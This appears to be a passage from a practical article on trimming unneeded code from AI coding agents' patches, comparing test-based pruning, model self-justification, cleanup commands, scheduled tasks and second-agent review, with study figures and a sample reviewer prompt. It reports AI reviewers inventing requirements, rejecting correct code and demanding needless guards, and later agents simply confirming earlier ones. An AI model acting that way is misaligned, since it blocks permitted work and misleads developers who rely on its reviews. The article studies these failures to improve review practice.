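Stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash are now available and may do better. The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CrashFixer's repairs, where it removed 8.9% to 9.9%. That is more consistent than Gemini's 2.8% to 10.5% on the same repairs, but still less than a third of what TRIM removed.

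### Error handling that no test covers

The main objection to trimming a patch this way is that a passing test suite doesn't prove that the removed code was useless. Suppose the shop's checkout page shows that a price is unavailable when it receives the shop's own `PriceUnavailable` error, but crashes on any other error. The agent writes this version:

```python
def get_price(sku):
    try:
        return price_service.fetch(sku)
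    except TimeoutError as error:
        raise PriceUnavailable(sku) from error
```

This handler is justified. But if the shop's only test checks for the price of 4.99, a cleanup pass will remove the handler just as it removed the `0.0`, and the tests will pass both times. The next timeout will crash the checkout page. Before starting the pass, developers can protect the handler by adding a test in which the service times out.

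Goel and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen. They took 2,495 agent patches and removed each block of code if the agent's own tests and the project's existing regression tests still passed without it. They didn't run the benchmark's tests for the issue, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They counted a block as needed if the benchmark's tests required it or if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

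The pruning removed 863 of the 5,060 blocks, and more than half of those removals were wrong. Afterwards, 10.9% of the patches no longer solved their task. Most of the wrong removals took out behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing ones covered.

Deleting everything the tests don't require would also remove much of the code that people wrote on purpose. In the developers' own patches for SWE-bench Verified, 434 of the 1,317 code blocks (33%) could be removed without failing the benchmark's tests. But when Goel's group tested nearly all of these blocks with extra inputs, removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 84% of cases.

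TRIM broke far fewer patches on the same benchmark (3 of 330). One possible reason is that it reruns all the tests the agent used during the session, while Goel's group reran a single test command. The two studies also used different models and removed pieces of different sizes, so the damage from a cleanup pass probably varies a lot between projects.

### Asking the agent to justify each block

In another method, Goel and colleagues showed 6,345 patches and the original issues to the models that had written the patches, or to closely related models. Each model had to justify every block of changes and drop any it couldn't.

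| Method | Unneeded code removed | Removals that were correct | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model justifies each block | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Remove a block if the agent's tests pass | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Remove a block if the agent's tests and the regression tests pass | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The justification-based method missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code but rarely broke anything. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers could apply the test-based methods only to patches whose tests they could rerun reliably.

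The models could also recognise, to some extent, useful code that no test covered. Among the blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't require, they removed 40.5% of those whose effect was missing from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of those whose effect was present in it. Running the tests can't separate the two groups, because the tests pass without either.

This suggests combining the two methods. The tests can produce a list of blocks that might be removable, and a developer or an agent can then name the requirement or possible failure each block handles. If nobody can name one, the block should be removed. If there is a good reason for the block, the developer should keep it and add a test for it, so that the next cleanup pass doesn't flag it again. Goel's group didn't measure this combination, but it uses each method for what that method did best in their study.

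Some patches may be best left as they are. *Refine After Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a small model trained to rewrite patches after an agent has finished. In the system's cautious modes, a filter can keep the original patch or use a language model to check whether a rewrite would be safe. A team could similarly leave code alone where tests cover little of it and a mistake would be serious, at least until someone has written better tests.

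### Simplify commands and delete-only agents

Many developers already run cleanup passes, often with commands built into their tools. Their accounts and the tools' manuals describe the practice but don't measure how much leftover code it removes or how often it breaks something.

Claude Code's `/simplify` command starts four agents in parallel on the changed code, according to Anthropic's command reference. They look for existing functions that the new code could reuse, ways to simplify the new code, inefficient code, and code at the wrong level of abstraction. Claude Code then applies the fixes directly, so it makes sense to commit before running the command and to run the tests afterwards. `/simplify` doesn't look for bugs, which `/code-review` does.

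Nous Research offers a command modelled on Claude Code's. Its instructions also divide the work among four agents, on the principle that each one searches more thoroughly when it looks for a single kind of problem. A user can also run just one of them, for example to look for wasted computation.

A project can automate this step by defining its own skill, or set of instructions, named `simplify`. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude will run this skill right before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The built-in `/simplify` doesn't run automatically. Running the cleanup before the commit puts the cleanup and the original change in the same commit. A developer who wants to keep them separate can commit the working version by hand first. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier* plugin has an agent that works on recently modified code without waiting for a command.

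These tools can restructure code as well as remove it, so a developer should check that the new structure replaced the old code. Of the two cleanups that Trivedi and Schmitt examined closely, only the one that replaced tangled functions helped the later agent. The other added helpers around the old logic.

An agent that can only propose deletions avoids that problem. Krisna's *Stop reviewing AI code. Start deleting it* gives the full instructions for a "trimmer" agent for Claude Code. The agent reads each changed file in full, lists every line it would cut with a reason for each, and groups the cuts by type, such as redundant guards or unused branches. It also judges whether the change would still work without those lines. It isn't allowed to propose rewrites, and the developer decides which cuts to accept. Krisna uses Haiku, Anthropic's smallest type of model, because larger ones tend to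 explain themselves instead of cutting.

The trimmer reads whole files, so it can find old lines outside the patch. But it only predicts that the program will still work after the cuts, so the developer has to make them and run the tests. Krisna's instructions tell the agent never to edit files but give it command-line access, which it could use to edit them. Removing that access would enforce the rule.

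Krisna also suggests a script that checks each file after Claude edits it and warns about signs of bloat, such as more than six lines that begin with `try`, `catch` or `except`. The agent's `get_price` has only four such lines, so it wouldn't trigger this warning unless the rest of the file had at least three more.

### Cleaning up in several turns

Some developers follow each new feature with several turns of refactoring. Hashimoto (2025), in *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, published every agent session used to build an update feature for Ghostty, a terminal program. The 16 sessions took place over two days and cost $15.98. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Hashimoto calls the cleanup step the "anti-slop session" and says that it keeps developers from blindly accepting the agent's code, because they have to understand code to clean it up. An automatic command may tidy the code,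 but it doesn't give the developer that understanding. Hashimoto also finds that later sessions go better when the code is well organised.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes how Hashimoto restructured some code by hand, then had the agent inspect the changes, update the dependent code and remove the old version. The agent can then see exactly what has replaced what, which it often can't work out by itself.

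Another developer in the study, Steinberger, leaves all refactoring to agents. The agents use jscpd to find duplicated code and Knip to find dead code, and they also update dependencies and reorganise files. Starting from a detector's report gives an agent a definite list to work through, but the list won't include fallbacks that still have callers.

A second pass that only removes edits will rarely find more to remove, as TRIM's results show. Further passes can help when they restructure the code, because merging two functions may leave a helper with no callers. It makes sense to stop when a pass removes nothing significant or starts to add new layers.

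### Scheduled cleanup

Duplicates that build up over many changes are easy to miss in a pass over one patch. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI handled this in a product written entirely by Codex. In five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up.

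The team then wrote its preferences into the repository as rules. One rule requires agents to use shared helper functions instead of writing their own. Another requires them to check data where it enters the program or use libraries that define its structure, so that later code doesn't rely on guesses about the data. Regular background Codex tasks now look for violations and open small pull requests (proposed changes) to fix them. The team can review most of these in under a minute and merges them automatically.

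Lopopolo says this has worked well so far, but doesn't report how much code the tasks remove or how often they cause bugs. The team had strict automatic checks on the structure of its code, and Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect as much automation without a similar investment. The team also doesn't know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

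Other teams can schedule similar work in Claude Code, where `/schedule` sets up recurring tasks in the cloud and `/loop` repeats a prompt while a session stays open. Scheduled cloud tasks can't read skills stored only in a developer's home folder, so teams should keep their own cleanup instructions in the repository.

For the online shop, a weekly task could run a dead-code detector, search for indirect uses of each reported function, and open a separate pull request for each removal. Small pull requests make mistakes easier to find and undo. The task should list suspicious fallbacks but leave them in place, because a week after the change the agent may be unable to tell whether someone asked for them.

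## Having a second agent review the change

Before merging a patch, a team can ask a second agent which parts to remove. The agent that wrote `get_price` has the whole session in its context, including its failed attempts and the reasons it gave for each handler. A second agent starts without that text, so those reasons can't influence its review of the fallback. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) cites research by Tsui in which models failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected the same mistakes when they came from an outside source. However, the second agent's context also won't include the shop's wish to retire the price file unless somebody adds it.

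Most pull requests that agents open on public GitHub still get no AI review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests opened by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In most of those cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. At OpenAI, by contrast, Codex reviews every pull request, according to *Best practices*, the company's guide to Codex.

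### The same model or a different one

A fresh session with the same model is the easiest reviewer to set up. But a model that writes needless fallbacks may also approve them during review, which is a reason to use a different model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. The test used ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts by the model, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. The fresh session made little difference, scoring 28.6% against 27.1% for the original session, a gap that could be due to chance. Song had earlier reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but it didn't hold up in a new analysis that left out a run of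 uncertain origin.

A different model found some different errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the code alone, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (40.7% versus 37.2%).

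Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, also found no clear benefit from mixing models. They had agents review 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed, and checked whether the bug was among the agent's top five findings. For bugs that people had caught before the merge, combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 68.0% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for reviews by three different models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol reached 65.6% at less than a third of the cost.

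The effect of a review can depend a lot on which model wrote the code and which one reviews it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming puzzles and review each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and its version replaced the original. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

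| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's programs, it repaired three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. In the cases that the researchers read, helpful reviews tended to repair one part of a program, while harmful ones often rewrote the program. In one case, GPT-5.5 broke its own program by deleting a guard needed for an edge case.

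The tests used only two models and short puzzles, but the results suggest choosing the reviewer for its ability. A team can start by having its strongest model review the patch in a fresh session, even if the same model wrote it. A weaker model from another company may do more harm than good, especially if it can change the code.

### The diff or the whole repository

A reviewer that sees only the diff works faster and stays focused on the change. But the diff for `get_price` doesn't show the scheduled job that writes `prices.csv`, or whether the checkout page can handle an error. It can also leave out old lines that the patch should have deleted.

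Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Giving the agent the whole repository helps only if it looks in the right places and understands what it finds. The agents in the study opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in just 8% of their turns. A reviewer looking for leftover code therefore needs specific instructions, such as to search for every remaining caller of a replaced function.

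The reviewer also needs the user's request, because the author agent's description of the change is a poor substitute. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both described it as correct. A comment such as "use the price file if the service is down" could similarly make the fallback in `get_price` look intentional.

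### Comments or proposed deletions

A reviewer that writes general comments can point out bugs, missing tests and poor design. One that may only propose deletions, like Krisna's trimmer, finds fewer problems but can't make the patch longer. The reviewer has to judge what the project doesn't need, which is difficult.

*What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) examines what people removed from 1,664 merged pull requests that agents had opened in 197 Python projects. The agents had added 12,343 methods (here, any Python function), and 323 of them (2.6%) were removed before the merge. Most of the pull requests were merged without revision. In the 397 that were revised, developers deleted 9.9% of the new methods, 6.0% individually and 3.9% by deleting the whole file.

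The researchers then tried to predict which methods would be deleted during review. They measured 23 features of each method, including its length, its complexity and whether it contained `try` and `except`. Deleted methods tended to be longer and to have longer names. The presence of `try` and `except` was not among the ten most useful features. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on these features. For comparison, GPT-4o read each method and made the same prediction.

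| Measure | Random forest | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted methods that it flagged (recall) | 82.5% | 2.6% |
| Flagged methods that developers had deleted (precision) | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| AUC | 0.871 | 0.621 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen deleted method as more likely to be deleted than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only about one in 20 of the methods the random forest flagged had actually been deleted, even though its AUC looks good. Developers deleted only about 1.6% of the methods individually, so at these rates the model flags roughly 27% of all methods (0.825 × 0.016 / 0.049). A reviewer could use the flags to decide where to look first, but they aren't grounds for deleting anything.

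GPT-4o almost always predicted that a method would survive. In one case it listed type hints, clear names and careful copying of data as strengths of a function that the developers had deleted. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that language models "conflate local code quality with system-level necessity". GPT-4o is an old model and was given only the method, so a current agent with the repository and the request should do better. The study also can't show how much unneeded code the developers missed, because it counts every surviving method as one to keep.

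### How many findings are useful

The best current AI reviewers find most known bugs. In the study by Yang's group, Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of tasks, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, at about $3 per review. But people were better at catching maintainability problems, and leftover code is usually one.

Estimates of false findings vary widely with the method of counting. In Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues' *CodeReviewBench* (2026), experts examined 150 comments by AI review tools and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared comments with a fixed list of known issues and got much lower figures:

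| Reviewer | Comments that matched a known issue | Known issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
| OpenCodeReview | 25–38% | 12–20% |

A valid comment about an issue missing from the list counts as false here, so the first column probably understates how many comments were useful.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined reviews in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the issue differently, so a rejected suggestion can still identify a real problem.

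These studies give reason to expect many false findings. But none of them measured how often a reviewer correctly identifies a needless fallback, so their figures don't predict how well asking a reviewer for deletions would work.

### When the reviewer asks for more code

A reviewer that looks for risks can almost always think of another failure to guard against. If the author agent adds every guard the reviewer suggests, the review makes the patch longer.

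The data from Zhong and colleagues are consistent with this. Each adopted AI suggestion added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. AI suggestions also raised code complexity slightly, while human ones lowered it. The effect is small, and the researchers didn't record how many of the added lines were guards. Suggestions from one AI tool, Greptile, reduced complexity, so the problem isn't inevitable.

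*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) shows that a prompt can make a reviewer reject correct code. Jin and Chen gave five models short Python functions and asked whether each met its written requirements. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct functions when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to fix any function it rejected. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%. But the stricter prompts also made both models accept fewer faulty functions.

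In 14.1% of the wrong rejections, the model invented a requirement. In others, it rejected the code over edge cases that the task didn't mention or errors that couldn't occur. The same reasoning leads an agent writing code to add needless guards. The models were also better at recognising missing logic than excess logic. When they correctly rejected a faulty function, their explanations identified the fault in 81% of the cases where logic was missing, but named the wrong kind of fault in 55% of the cases where the function contained excess logic.

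Jin and Chen reduced wrong rejections by running the code. They tested the original function and the model's proposed fix, and overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made it worse. On HumanEval, this cut wrong rejections from an average of 54.8% to 16.3%, though the models then accepted slightly more faulty code. A developer can apply the same idea by asking for an input that fails without the proposed guard.

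A second review can add more false findings than real ones. Song had Opus 4.6 review the 30 pieces once or twice. A single review found, on average, 2.6 of the five planted errors and produced 5.2 false findings. With a second, independent review, the averages rose to 3.1 errors and 9.7 false findings. When the second reviewer also saw questions about the work and an author's answers, they were 3.0 and 8.5. In a pilot, reviewers who saw such answers had started criticising them instead of the work.

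For one piece of code, the first review found three real errors. The second added seven findings, only one of which was real. The others included speculation about performance, matters of style and hypothetical edge cases. Some findings counted as false in the experiment may have been real faults that nobody had planted, but the pattern is still a reason to stop after one general review. Song's comparison of mixed and same-model pairs counted only the errors found, so it doesn't show how many false findings the additional review produced.

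### Shared blind spots and automatic acceptance

A second model can miss the same errors as the first. In Song's comparison of reviewers, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together failed to find 65 of the 150 planted errors. Sessions with different models shared 37–46% of the errors they found, compared with 52–62% for two sessions with the same model. Models may also share a tendency to favor fallbacks, since all eight models in the ParanoiaEval study often guarded against failures that couldn't happen. But that study tested whether models write such guards, not whether they approve them in review.

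There is less evidence about whether author agents accept every comment. Zhong's group found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code. About 31% of the conversations led directly to a related change, so author agents didn't act on everything, but a person may have made some of those decisions. The evidence for the worry about fully automatic loops is still mostly anecdotal. Song describes a small pilot in which later agents could see the conclusions of earlier ones and simply confirmed them.

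In the puzzles, GPT-5.5's versions automatically replaced Opus 4.7's programs without anyone checking them, and the pass rate fell by 8.6 points. Real projects may also lack that check. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the merged pull requests reviewed by an AI tool had no human activity after the review.

### A reviewer prompt for `get_price`

The shop could run this prompt in a fresh session, with read access to the whole repository and no permission to edit it:

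```text
Review the change to get_price against the main branch. Do not edit files.

The user asked: "Make get_price use the price service and retire the
file reader."

Which lines can go? Read every changed function in full, including lines
the patch did not touch, and search the repository for anything that only
the old code used. For each group of lines that can go, give:
- the file and line numbers
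- the evidence that nothing needs them: the part of the request that
  retires them, or the search you ran and what it found
- what the checkout page would do without them if the service failed
- a test that would fail if removing them were a mistake

Comments and the pull request description are claims to check, not evidence.
A passing test suite does not prove that code is unused.

The reviewing agent should suggest a new guard or fallback only if it can name an input or failure that reaches the code and show what goes wrong.

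List the most harmful leftovers first. Put anything you cannot settle under
"Questions". If nothing can go, write "Nothing to remove".
```

The last sentence gives the reviewer an acceptable answer when the patch is already clean, which should make it less likely to invent findings. In Codex, a developer can give these instructions to the `/review` command. OpenAI suggests putting general rules for every review in a file such as `code_review.md` and referring to it in `AGENTS.md`, though the request itself has to change with each task.

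For the agent's `get_price`, a good review would list the same group of lines that the cleanup pass removed. As evidence, it would cite the request and a search showing that only `get_price` calls `read_price_file`. The review should also report `prices.csv` and the scheduled job that writes it. If the reviewer can't tell whether another team uses the file, that uncertainty belongs under "Questions".

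A developer who knows what the change is for then accepts or rejects each group. If the shop has decided to keep the file as a backup until 31 January, the developer rejects the deletion of `read_price_file` but can still accept the removal of the final `0.0`. The developer sends only the accepted deletions back to the author agent, so that it doesn't act on the rest of the review.

After the agent makes the deletions, the developer runs the full test suite, including the test that makes the service fail, and reads the new diff to check that nothing else changed. This doesn't require another general review.

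As with the instruction file, the shop should first try the prompt on old changes, including some clean ones. It should count the unneeded lines the reviewer found, the needed lines the reviewer proposed deleting, and the new code the reviewer requested. If the reviewer keeps asking for more code on clean changes, the shop should tighten the prompt or try another model before using the reviewer on new work.
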